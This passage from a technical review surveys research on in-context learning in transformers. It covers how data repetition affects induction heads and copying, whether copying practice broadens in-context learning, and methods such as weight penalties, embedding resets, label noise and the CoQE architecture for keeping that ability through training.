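where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the size of the vocabulary and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it 4.8 times as long. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that context length matters so much because two attention patterns have to develop together. The linear delay that Nguyen and Reddy found with one attention layer, and the quadratic one that Muşat and colleagues derived for two, fit this idea.

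The researchers added within-sequence repetition by including the query's pair several times in the context. They added across-sample repetition by using two tokens as the query more often than the rest. They tested the models on sequences without either kind of repetition. Within-sequence repetition made ICL emerge up to about four times as fast, and across-sample repetition up to about twice as fast. They did not try favouring any other number of tokens, so the difference between these speedups may not hold more generally.

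More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too much hurt test performance. If only the query's pair occurs more than once, a model can answer with the most frequent value without matching the query. This shortcut fails when every pair occurs once.

With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this recovery to the few training sequences in which the query's pair did not repeat. If the pair occurs eight times on average among 32 randomly filled positions, it occurs exactly once in only about one sequence in a thousand, so training corrects the shortcut only slowly.

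### Repetition in natural text

The evidence that repetition within a sequence speeds up emergence is weaker in natural text. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small language models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the share of text chunks in which some pair of adjacent tokens occurred more than once.

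With more repetition, induction heads strengthened faster once they began to form and ended up stronger, but they did not begin to form significantly earlier. The correlation between repetition and starting time was −0.64, the direction Zucchet and colleagues would predict, but the experiment had too few settings to rule out chance. When only 30 per cent of chunks contained a repeated pair, the heads did not form at all.

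The researchers also generated artificial text in which they could separately control how often a token recurred and how often it was followed by the same token as before. The second property, which they call reliability, mattered more. When one token in ten was a repeat, induction heads formed if reliability was at least 30 per cent, but not if it was 10 or 20 per cent. At 10 per cent reliability, they never formed, even when nine tokens in ten were repeats. In the associative-recall task, repetition is perfectly reliable, which may be one reason it helps so much there.

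The two studies' findings on context length also seem to conflict. When the context was twice as long, induction heads formed after about 35 per cent fewer training steps in natural text, but after far more steps in associative recall. Aoyama and colleagues note that a longer stretch of text contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step, but also makes the right token harder to find. They think the benefits outweigh this difficulty in natural text. Because each step covered more tokens, though, the heads in natural text formed after about 30 per cent more tokens when the context was twice as long.

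### When copying depends on luck

Copying can emerge unreliably in models trained on music. In *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, Fathi (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict folk tunes one token at a time. Many of the tunes have sections marked to be played twice, and the dataset contains both repetitions in full, so whole passages recur exactly.

Fathi trained models with three window lengths, where the window is the number of earlier tokens a model can see. For each length, he trained ten models with different random seeds for 200 passes over the data. The table shows how often a model could have copied, meaning that the 16 tokens before the one it had to predict had already occurred within its window.

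| Window, in tokens | Predictions with an earlier match in view, per cent | Models with a sudden improvement | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 96 | 16.5 | 6 of 10 | After 41 to 172 passes |
| 192 | 53.0 | 10 of 10 | After 34 to 60 passes |

Fathi overwrote the earlier occurrence of a passage to confirm that models with long windows were copying. With a window of 336 tokens, the loss on repeated passages rose from 0.19 to 1.06 bits per token, slightly above the loss on passages that had not occurred before. Overwriting unrelated passages made no difference.

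The split among models with 96-token windows resembles Nguyen and Reddy's finding that networks near a threshold can learn opposite strategies because of small random differences at the start. But the four unsuccessful models may only have been slower. They already predicted repeated passages better than new ones, and several models were still improving when training ended. Fathi's usual rule for stopping training early would have ended two of the six successful runs before they improved. On a second collection of tunes, three models with 96-token windows gave similar results.

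A longer window contains more repeats but also more of the tune, so the table does not isolate the effect of repetition. It does show that a single training run can be misleading. A researcher who trained only one model with a 96-token window could have concluded either that such models learn to copy or that they don't, depending on the run.

Fathi's experiments also provide rare evidence of the two kinds of repetition having opposing effects. In the runs above, Fathi shifted each training excerpt up or down in pitch by a random amount every time the model saw it. This preserves the repeats within a tune, but the model sees exactly the same sequence less often. Without the shifts, models stopped improving on held-out tunes within 24 passes, and only one of three models with a 336-token window learned to copy well, compared with all three when the shifts were used.

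This suggests that repeating data across samples can prevent a model from learning to copy, even when there is plenty of repetition within each sequence. But Fathi did not design the comparison to test this, and ended training soon after a model stopped improving, so the models without shifts also had less time to learn. With a 96-token window, the average loss was slightly lower without the shifts.

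### Repeated documents and damage to copying

The best-known evidence that across-sample repetition harms ICL comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues' *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained language models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiments, 90 per cent of these tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the rest from a smaller set of text that it saw many times.

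Repeating data a moderate number of times harmed performance most. When 0.1 per cent of the data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed only about as well on new text as a model half its size. Repeating a larger set a few times, or a tiny set thousands of times, did much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model gives up capacity in order to memorise the repeated text. The larger model normally has a loss of about 2.0 per token and the smaller one about 2.2, while memorised text has a loss of zero. If memorising a tenth of the training tokens costs the larger model half its capacity, its average loss is

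$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly less than 2.0, so training favours the exchange even though the model gets worse at all other text. The model cannot memorise a larger set with fewer repeats, and memorising a tiny set takes up little capacity.

Repeated data harmed copying more than general performance. The copying test was the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated 11 times. With 3 per cent repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied only as well as a model a third of their size. Their loss on ordinary text matched that of a model at most 15 per cent smaller. A measure of how well attention heads find earlier matches fell, on average, to the level of a model 32 per cent smaller.

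The damage to individual predictions could be severe. A one-layer model trained without repeats gave the correct ending a probability above 97 per cent after "Pot" in the last three occurrences of "Potters", while one trained with repeats gave it less than 4 per cent. The researchers could not establish the exact cause in a two-layer model, where either weaker induction heads or interference from other heads could explain the results.

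All the models saw the same amount of text, so the smaller ones trained for unusually long relative to their size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with amounts of text matched to model size and also found that a moderate number of repeats was worst. At the most harmful setting, their largest model, with 344 million weights, reached a loss that a model trained without repeats could have reached with 67 per cent of the computation.

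However, Chudnovsky and colleagues report the effect on loss, not on copying or induction heads, so their results do not confirm that repeated data disproportionately harms copying. They also found a similar peak in a linear regression with duplicated examples. That model has no attention heads, so a rise in loss from repeated data is not by itself evidence of damage to ICL.

Repeating the entire dataset a few times seems much less harmful. According to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes were as effective as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Later work suggests that many passes are actively harmful. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the harm from repetition grew faster than the number of repeats, and in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the loss eventually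 rose instead of levelling off. These findings also concern loss, not ICL.

### Speed, generalisation and persistence

It is easy to read "repetition helps in-context learning" as a claim that repetition makes it last. The experiments in fact measured other things.

| Finding | Kind of repetition | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ICL emerges up to four times as fast (Zucchet and colleagues) | Within sequences | Speed |
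| ICL emerges up to twice as fast (Zucchet and colleagues) | Across samples | Speed |
| Heavy repetition teaches a shortcut (Zucchet and colleagues) | Within sequences | Generalisation |
| Induction heads become stronger, but not clearly sooner (Aoyama and colleagues) | Within sequences | Strength after emergence |
| More models learn to copy with longer windows (Fathi) | Within sequences | Emergence within a fixed training time |
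| Copying is worse at the end of training (Hernandez and colleagues) | Across samples | Generalisation |

None of these experiments could easily have detected the kind of fading seen on Omniglot. In associative recall, the pairings change in every sequence, so the model has no stored answers to use in place of ICL. Fathi kept the version of each model that did best on held-out tunes, which would hide any later decline. Hernandez and colleagues compared copying in finished models, so the models that copied poorly may have lost the ability or never fully developed it.

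Repetition within a sequence may well help ICL persist, while repetition across the training set may well make it fade sooner. Exact copies within image sequences slowed or prevented fading, whereas repetition across samples trains a model more on recall. On Omniglot, ICL faded faster when the same amount of data contained fewer classes, so that each class came up more often. Repetition across samples could make ICL both appear and disappear sooner, although nobody has tested both effects in the same experiment.

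## Does practice at copying give a language model broader in-context learning?

Exact copies helped in-context learning (ICL) form on images and brain recordings, so practice at copying might also help a language model. This idea draws on the older view that induction heads, which copy, are the basis of ICL in general. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 162 million weights and tested whether it could continue a random string that had appeared earlier in its input. The training loss settled after about 5 billion tokens, but copying stayed poor until 10 billion and improved sharply at around 15 billion. Randomly switching off some of the attention during training made this improvement happen earlier, at 10 billion tokens. Lv and colleagues hoped that better copying would lead to better ICL, but they lacked the resources to train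 models good enough at ICL to test this.

Researchers have since tested the link between copying and broader ICL by adding practice at copying and by removing the incentive to copy. Neither change had the effect on the rest of ICL expected under the older view.

### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed copying exercises into the pretraining of language models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict the second half only by copying. At the start of training, half of the ordinary texts came with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Some models instead got exercises with the second half reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. A control model of each size trained only on ordinary text,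 for the same number of steps and amount of computation.

The exercises barely changed few-shot scores on 14 standard benchmarks. At each model size, the best model trained with exercises scored within 0.3 percentage points of the control. But average scores were only 22 to 24 per cent, and several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score 25 per cent or more. A real difference could easily go undetected at scores this low.

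A set of 19 simpler tests is more informative. In each, the model must work out from ten examples what to do with a word or a list, such as capitalising the word or picking an item from the list. The copying exercises made little difference at the two smaller model sizes. Among the largest models, the one trained only on ordinary text did clearly best.

The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the exercises replaced some of the ordinary text, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of practising copying from the effect of training on less ordinary text.

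### A circuit that is present and a circuit that the model needs

Sabry and Belz also scored every attention head on how well it copied. In the two smaller sizes, the exercises moved induction heads two or three layers earlier in the network and slightly increased their number, from three to five in one and from seven to eight in the other. In the largest size, the model trained on copying had six induction heads, while the control had 12. The increase in induction activity, which the paper describes as reliable, holds only for the smaller models.

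A head with a high score can copy, but the model may not depend on it. Other heads may do the same job, or the model may solve its tasks another way. To measure dependence, Sabry and Belz switched off the strongest induction head in every layer and reran the simpler tests, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the change in the average test score as a percentage of the model's normal score.

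| Model size | Ordinary text only: induction heads off | Ordinary text only: random heads off | With copying exercises: induction heads off | With copying exercises: random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

At every size, the model trained only on ordinary text lost the most. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training makes a model depend on a few essential heads, while the exercises create heads that can replace one another. The test does not rule out the possibility that the models trained with exercises rely less on copying altogether. The figures are also noisy. Switching off random heads raised one model's score by 17 per cent, which is as large as most of the effects of interest.

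### Taking away the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports the opposite experiment. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 41.7 billion tokens, but left out of the loss every token an induction head could have predicted. If "Mara Quill" occurs twice in a text, the second "Quill" does not count towards the loss, although the model still reads it. This rule excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

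The rule removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to avoid it. If "Mara" occurs again and the token after it counts toward the loss, that token has not followed "Mara" before in the text, or the rule would have excluded it. Copying is therefore wrong every time the loss measures it. This fits the result that, of the ten heads best at finding earlier matches, six made the matched token less likely, compared with two in a model trained normally.

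After 5,000 steps, the altered model could continue a repeated random sequence with 13.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 per cent, so the drop came from which tokens were left out, not how many. By the end of training, the altered model was still 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary one. It could still copy to some extent, so the paper's present title fits better than its original one, *In-Context Learning Without Copying*.

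The researchers then compared two kinds of few-shot task, with five examples in each prompt. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt, such as when the model has to pick the first of five words. In an abstractive task, the model has to produce the answer itself. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" it should write "Cairo".

| Task | Ordinary model, per cent | Model with no reward for copying, per cent |
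|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of five words | 95.6 | 17.1 |
| Average of 34 abstractive tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| The same 34, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Judge the sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |

Performance fell sharply on the extractive tasks but not, on average, on the abstractive ones. How the two models compare depends on the test, as the sentiment task shows. It has only two possible answers, so the right one usually appears among the examples, which gives an advantage to a model that copies labels. Excluding the right answer from the examples puts such a model at a disadvantage. When the text is positive, every example is then labeled negative, and a model that infers the possible labels from the prompt will get it wrong.

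Past-tense, plural and translation tasks give a fairer comparison because their answers rarely appear among the examples. The altered model did better on these, averaging 39.8 per cent against 30.3 on four language tasks, and 6.1 against 4.3 on eight translation tasks, where both models did poorly.

Abstractive tasks measure only part of ICL, however. When a model names Cairo as the capital of Egypt, the examples in the prompt show that the task is to name capitals, but the answer comes from the model's weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to recognise a familiar task without being good at copying, but it is not evidence that such a model can pick up new information from its prompt. The extractive results suggest that it does this poorly.

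The two models also learned to do abstractive tasks, in which the examples do not contain the answer, at about the same stage of training. This weakens the idea that the sudden appearance of induction heads triggers the rest of ICL. Part of the evidence for that idea was that the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text widens abruptly in ordinary training. When the researchers measured the gap only on tokens that copying could not predict, the abrupt change disappeared and the gap was about the same in both models.

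Disabling just two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but affected the altered model much less. A trained model can therefore depend heavily on a circuit even if the ability can develop without it. The large losses from switching off heads in Sabry and Belz's control models show how those models work, but not that other models must work the same way.

The main comparison uses one random seed per model. Two more seeds and a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

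### When copying gives the wrong answer

In most few-shot tests, a model can reach the right answer either by imitating a similar example or by combining several pieces of information in the prompt. Yang and colleagues designed a test in which the two methods give different answers. Each prompt introduces endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-il" for small, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. The prompt shows three of the four combinations of size and number on other words, such as "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model must produce the word for many big wugs. The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that imitates the closest example, "zud-or-um", will answer "wug-or-um". The words and endings change in every prompt, so the model cannot have memorised them.

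The main measure is the copied answer's share of the combined probability of these two answers. Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70 per cent, eight gave it at most 30 per cent, and three fell in between. The table shows five of the 17 models. The ranking covers four candidate answers, so guessing would put the right one first 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Share going to the copied answer, per cent | Ranks the right answer first, per cent | Writes the right answer unaided, per cent |
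|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 58 | 11 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21 | 69 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9 | 86 | 43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 100 | 93 |

Size does not explain the split, since Pythia 12B is about seven times as large as Qwen3 1.7B. The amount of training text alone does not explain it either, since one model learned to combine the endings within 1 trillion tokens and another had not done so after 5 trillion.

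Yang and colleagues tested which part of the prompt decided the answer by preventing the final position from attending to particular words. In the Pythia models, hiding the ending of the closest example changed the preference about twice as much as hiding the requested word, "many". In the models that answered correctly, hiding "many" mattered several times more.

They then followed this change through the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B.

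| Training tokens | What the model begins to do |
|---|---|
| 11 billion | Repeats the new word it has to inflect |
| 76 billion | Gives the right ending for the first attribute, such as size, on its own |
| 224 billion | Writes combinations that the prompt shows on other words |
| 338 billion | Gives the right ending for the second attribute, such as number, on its own |
| 336 to 630 billion | Relies more on the requested word than on the closest example |
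| 1.5 trillion | Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance |
| 3.6 trillion | Writes the missing combination in at least 15 per cent of cases |

The model could copy a word after less than 1 per cent of the training it needed to reach the last of these milestones. For much of the remaining training, it scored below chance on the missing combination because it kept choosing the copied answer. Between 630 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the model had already begun to use its prompt differently, but its accuracy did not reveal the change.

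The length of this delay depends on the test. When the researchers replaced the word endings with short codes, the same model passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, with no visible gap between when its reliance changed and when its accuracy rose. But in every series of checkpoints that ended above chance, the model had relied more on the requested word than on the closest example at least once by the time accuracy rose.

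### Practice at combining, and suppression of copying

Yang and colleagues tested whether blocking copying would be enough to let a model reach the right answer. They continued the pretraining of SmolLM2, a family of small open models from Hugging Face. In the version with 360 million weights, they applied a penalty whenever the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer attended to the end of the closest example. That attention fell almost to zero, but the model still never wrote the right answer. Interfering with 16 induction heads in a Pythia model had a similar result. The model copied shown combinations 56 per cent of the time instead of 81, but its success with missing combinations rose only from 5 to 11 per cent.

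Practice worked much better. The researchers replaced 3 per cent of the 1.7-billion-weight version's training text with synthetic documents in the style of the test but with different words and endings. The share going to the copied answer fell from 82 per cent to almost nothing within 50 million tokens, of which only about 1.5 million came from these documents. By then the model wrote the right answer 56 per cent of the time, and by the end it almost always did. Its loss on ordinary text hardly changed. Real passages that defined a term and later used it had no such effect.

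In a variation on this experiment, the 360-million-weight model trained on some documents in which every combination it had to produce already appeared on another word. It never had to build a missing combination, yet it learned to do so about as well as a model that had practised it. In these documents, a model can succeed by finding the example that matches both requested attributes and reusing its two endings. This is still copying, but the model has to choose the right example to copy from. Sabry and Belz's exercises require no such choice, because the text to copy is always the string just before. That may be why their exercises taught so little beyond copying, though nobody has compared the two kinds of practice directly.

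Similar practice worked less smoothly for Pythia 1.4B when the fine-tuning prompts already showed every requested combination. After 250 steps, the model relied even more on the closest example than it had before fine-tuning. By 500 steps, it had switched to the requested word. Models that practised directly on missing combinations switched within about 20 steps. Practice with shown combinations can therefore strengthen crude copying before the model learns a better method.

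What the models learned transferred little to other tasks. Yang and colleagues added a small set of weights to each of five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and trained the added weights on the synthetic documents. All five models then had perfect or nearly perfect scores on the made-up words. On two established tests of combining instructions, none improved by the criteria set in advance, and two models did worse on one of the tests.

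Another kind of practice helped a model classify texts with unfamiliar labels. Researchers had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises, each of which defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that only the definition could answer. They fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-weight SmolLM2 on these exercises and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original documents. Both models then classified texts using made-up symbols in place of the usual class names. The exercises raised accuracy by 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 percentage points on three datasets that were not used in the exercises. Accuracy also rose when the prompt swapped the usual names, a test much like the flip test. But the model still failed the made-up-word test, and it did slightly worse on questions about relations between people or places described in the prompt.

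### Learning when not to copy

The fine-tuning experiments in *Contrast Matters* help explain why a model needs choices during practice. A model that trains only with close matches in its context is under less pressure to learn the task itself, because it can rely on the examples. In translation, models trained this way stored less of the task in their weights, judging by how much their output changed when the researchers added irrelevant examples to an empty prompt. This helps explain why they did badly on sentences with no close match.

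A model trained only with random examples has the opposite problem, because it learns not to use them. When the prompt contained a very close match, such models translated worse than models fine-tuned without examples.

The evidence that close matches lead to careless copying is weaker. The increase in such copying was mild and did not appear consistently on real data. The test with shuffled answers is also unlike anything a user would normally write, so it shows a tendency but doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice. Real training sets may also limit the problem, because many sentences have no close match, so their "similar" examples are rather different. This probably explains why training with similar examples did no harm on a database-query task with a small pool of examples.

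The remedy was contrast, a mixture of relevant and irrelevant examples. The paraphrases helped with very close matches, but without the similar examples taken from the real data, models did worse on inputs with moderately close matches. The mixture worked well across a wide range of proportions. However, the researchers did not give each method the same total computation, and producing the paraphrases requires a second language model.

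As in the made-up-word experiments, practice helped when the prompt mixed useful examples with distracting, less relevant ones. Training on exact copies may therefore help start ICL in a model that cannot yet match anything, as with photographs, but do little to extend it in a language model that already copies well.

### How long the effects last

None of these experiments tests whether practice at copying makes ICL last through very long training. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, which had trained on about 20 tokens per weight. *Contrast Matters* tracked a decline in the use of examples, but during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues continued training for about a billion tokens and kept the synthetic documents in the mixture throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the new skill would last after those documents were removed.

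*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* provides a little evidence of change over time. In its ordinary model, the strongest matching heads (12 out of 128) appeared suddenly and then weakened, but the model remained good at copying. A fall in individual heads' scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing its ability to copy.

Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2 7B the longest, to 3.9 trillion tokens. Once the model relied more on the requested word than on the closest example, it continued to at every later checkpoint, and its ability to write missing combinations was still growing near the end. But the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2 briefly went back to relying on the closest example, and in SmolLM3, a later model from Hugging Face, the influence of the closest example fell and then recovered. All of these models trained on ordinary text with whatever repetition it contained,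 so these results don't establish whether more or less copying would have changed the outcome.

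## What other ways of preserving in-context learning have been tested?

Researchers have tried to preserve in-context learning (ICL) by penalising large weights, erasing memorised information, making recall harder, redesigning the network and stopping training early. Most of these methods work by weakening in-weights learning (IWL), so it matters how much the model can still recall afterwards. Many of the experiments were also short. Some ran for only 100,000 to 250,000 steps, while ICL on Omniglot can take tens of millions of steps to fade.

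### Penalising large weights

L2 regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Here $w_i$ are the network's weights and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Training now favours a solution with larger weights only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. Suppose memorising the labels would cut the prediction loss from 0.010 to 0.001 but raise the sum of squared weights by 100. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the penalty rises by 0.01, more than the gain of 0.009, so training favours ICL. With $\lambda = 0.00001$, the penalty rises by only 0.001, so training favours memorising.

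In 2023, Singh and colleagues tried several strengths of the weight penalty on Omniglot. As the penalty grew, ICL declined more slowly after its peak, until it no longer declined within the runs. Instead, IWL rose slightly and then faded. The researchers concluded that the ICL circuit requires smaller weights than memorising does. Above a strength of 0.0001, however, ICL became transient again and IWL never rose above zero.

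The effect also depended on which weights the researchers penalised. A penalty on the image encoder alone reduced the fading, as a penalty on the feed-forward layers alone had done, but a penalty on the attention layers alone did not. The encoder turns each drawing into a vector, so it is a natural place to store what distinguishes one character from another. The selective penalties therefore seem to protect ICL by making such information harder to store, so they probably also reduce recall somewhat.

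Developers of language models usually use a different form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a term to the loss. Singh and colleagues note that in earlier language-model experiments, weight decay improved results only late in training, perhaps when ICL would otherwise have faded. The connection to ICL is a guess, because the improvement was in general performance.

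### Erasing what the embeddings have memorised

Weight decay did not preserve structural ICL, the ability to handle tokens whose embeddings carry no information. Anand and colleagues turned to active forgetting, a method from research on adapting language models to new languages. Every $k$ steps, it replaces all the token embeddings with new random numbers and leaves the rest of the network alone. This erases whatever the embeddings had stored about particular words, so the network has to rely on context. Random embeddings also become familiar, because the network is trained on them after every reset.

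The researchers tested this on an artificial language of 10,000 nouns and adjectives. A small model had to work out from a short sentence whether it was being asked about a noun or an adjective, then repeat the sentence's words in the matching order. With a reset every 1,000 steps, it became almost perfect on tokens it had never seen, no matter how skewed the word frequencies were. But accuracy dropped after each reset, and the model no longer relied on recall even for common words.

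Temporary forgetting avoids this drawback by resetting the embeddings only during the first $N$ steps and then training them normally. The model could still handle unseen tokens after the resets stopped, presumably because the rest of the network had already learned a method that worked without informative embeddings. Common words then gained useful embeddings, while rare words kept embeddings that were close to random. On very skewed data, temporary forgetting raised accuracy on the rarest words from near zero to almost perfect.

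The balance depends on how long the forgetting period lasts. A long period acts like active forgetting, while a short one only sometimes preserved structural ICL, so the researchers had to search for good values of $k$ and $N$. In a version of the Omniglot task with learned tokens, they reset the embeddings every 1,000 steps for the first 8,000 steps. The model kept its structural ICL and showed about 90 per cent as much recall on common tokens.

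Structural ICL normally disappears early, so these experiments could show that forgetting prevents the loss, but they are weaker evidence that the effect is permanent. The two strategies also coexisted only when word frequencies were skewed. Anand and colleagues expect a model to rely on context alone if all words are about equally common.

The researchers used a gentler variant for an already pretrained model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia sentences for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10 per cent of the tokens with random vectors and restoring the original embeddings after each step. The score on syllogisms with an unseen term rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while the score with ordinary letters fell only from 0.933 to 0.923. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left the score on unseen terms well below chance.

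This effect is large and has little downside, and the fine-tuning text was not written to teach syllogisms. But the test uses only one form of syllogism and compares only two possible answers. It also measures how models handle unseen tokens, not the few-shot ability that language models seem to keep anyway.

### Making recall harder

If ICL fades because recall works well, making recall harder should help preserve ICL. Bratulić and colleagues tested this on Omniglot data without exact copies. As they raised the number of characters from 200 to 1,600, the model learned the labels more slowly and became better at ICL.

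They then added label noise to the sets of 200, 400 and 600 characters, where ICL had been poor or absent. In 20 per cent of the sequences, they gave the query's class the label of another class. For example, if character X normally has the label 24, a swapped sequence might label every X in the context 87, making 87 the right answer. This made ICL strong even with 200 characters, and recall again developed more slowly.

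The two changes may differ in how long they help. With more classes, a model needs longer to memorise the labels, but once it has done so, recall works as well as before. This fits the 2023 finding that extra classes only postpone fading. With label noise, recall never becomes fully reliable. The best a model can do from memory is to give the usual label a probability of 0.8 and divide the rest among the other 199 labels. Its average loss is then

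$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{199} \approx 1.56$$

however long it trains, whereas copying from a bursty context can bring the loss close to zero. The hybrid strategy CIWL has a similar problem, because the usual label is normally missing from a swapped context. Label noise could therefore make ICL last, at least in principle. The experiments cannot confirm it, because they stopped after 250,000 steps of 16 sequences, or 4 million sequences in total.

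Label noise also puts deliberate errors in the training data. In a bursty sequence, the model can find the new label in the context, but when the context doesn't include the query's class, the model can't know the new label and inevitably loses some accuracy. With harder images, from 15 classes of ImageNet photographs, label noise produced only weak ICL unless the researchers also added exact copies.

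Making recall easier works against ICL. When Bratulić and colleagues used an image encoder already trained on other images, the model learned the labels quickly and ICL never emerged. In 2023, Singh and colleagues had seen ICL emerge with such an encoder, though it faded sooner. All of Singh and colleagues' sequences were bursty, whereas 10 per cent of Bratulić and colleagues' sequences could be solved only by recall.

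A more powerful image encoder can also prevent ICL, even without any pretraining. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, widened the encoder from 64 to 512 but still passed only 64 numbers per image to a 12-layer transformer. On moderately skewed data, the ICL score fell from 84.2 per cent to 50.5, which is chance, while the IWL score rose from 65.1 to 79.6.

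### Keeping context and stored knowledge apart

Chen and colleagues traced the conflict to the vector at the query's position, which has to describe both the drawing and what the context shows about it. In models good at recall, these vectors clustered clearly by character but hardly changed with the label in the context. In models good at ICL, they changed with the label but did not separate the characters well. This is a correlation, but it suggested a different design.

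The researchers' model, CoQE, has two parts. A sample encoder turns each image into a vector $\phi(x)$ without access to the context. A task encoder reads the context and produces a vector for each label that appears in it. The score of label $c$ for the query $x$ is

$$s_c = \omega_c^\top \phi(x)$$

where $\omega_c$ is the vector for that label. Every label also has a stored vector, which the model learns during training and uses whenever the label is absent from the context. Suppose the context pairs character X with 0. The task encoder computes a vector for 0 that should match drawings of X, so a new X gets the label 0. If neither X nor its usual label 24 is in the context, the stored vector for 24 can still supply the answer.

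Chen and colleagues compared this design with two earlier remedies on Omniglot. The table shows average accuracy across five datasets that differed in burstiness and skew. Guessing gives 50 per cent on the ICL test.

| Model | ICL, per cent | IWL, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer transformer, 0.9 million weights | 64.4 | 47.3 |
| The same, with L2 regularisation | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| The same, with temporary forgetting | 50.5 | 39.7 |
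| CoQE, 1 million weights | 88.7 | 79.2 |
| CoQE, 2 million weights | 90.7 | 86.7 |

CoQE clearly did best at combining the two abilities, but each run had only 100,000 steps of 24 sequences, or 2.4 million sequences in total. In the 2023 experiments, ICL had not yet peaked by 16 million sequences. The comparison is therefore a poor test of L2 regularisation, which is meant to prevent a later decline, and it does not show that CoQE would keep ICL through long training.

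The separation also does not preserve ICL by itself. During training, the vectors computed from the context tended to become copies of the stored ones. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the scores that used the context and increased it as training went on. Without the noise, ICL appeared and then fell to 55.1 per cent, while IWL reached 99.6. With the amount of noise they chose, ICL scored 91.2 and IWL 89.3, and larger amounts lowered both. The same kind of noise did not help an ordinary transformer. Even with noise, CoQE's ICL score dipped between 10,000 and 30,000 steps before it recovered.

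Chen and colleagues also tested CoQE on token vectors taken from three Llama models and grouped into classes. An ordinary transformer stayed at chance on ICL, while CoQE scored between 65 and 80 per cent, and its IWL score fell by less than three percentage points.

Chen and colleagues ran one experiment with a pretrained language model, GPT-2. They fine-tuned it for 300 steps on word problems paired with the sums needed to solve them, and blocked attention from the question to those sums so that the model encoded the two separately. Some sums in the ICL test used letters. For instance, given L + Y = E, the model had to answer E when asked for the total of L pages and Y pages. CoQE did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, while L2 regularisation and temporary forgetting did worse. They note that L2 regularisation may need millions of steps to work and that temporary forgetting targets random,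 unfamiliar inputs, which this test did not contain.

The design has a narrow range of uses so far. It requires someone to mark which part of the input is context and which is the query, but most text has no such division. The theory behind the design also covers only single-value answers.

### Growing or looping the layers

Kapl and colleagues changed how a model gains depth, by either growing or looping it. A grown model starts with a few layers. At intervals, the researchers duplicate a block in the middle, and the copies then train independently. A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times. In experiments on Omniglot, they compared a model grown from 4 to 12 layers within the first 100,000 steps, a looped model that applied four layers three times, and ordinary transformers with 4 and 12 layers.

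ICL declined in both the grown and looped models but stayed higher than in the 12-layer transformer. Both also had lower IWL than that transformer, with the looped model lowest. The grown model's advantage may come mainly from starting small, since the four-layer transformer did about as well.

Chen and colleagues found that depth had the opposite effect. Their four-layer transformers stayed at chance on ICL on all five datasets, while their 12-layer ones learned it on three. Their runs were much shorter and always included some sequences that could not be solved from context, but it is unclear whether these differences explain the conflict.

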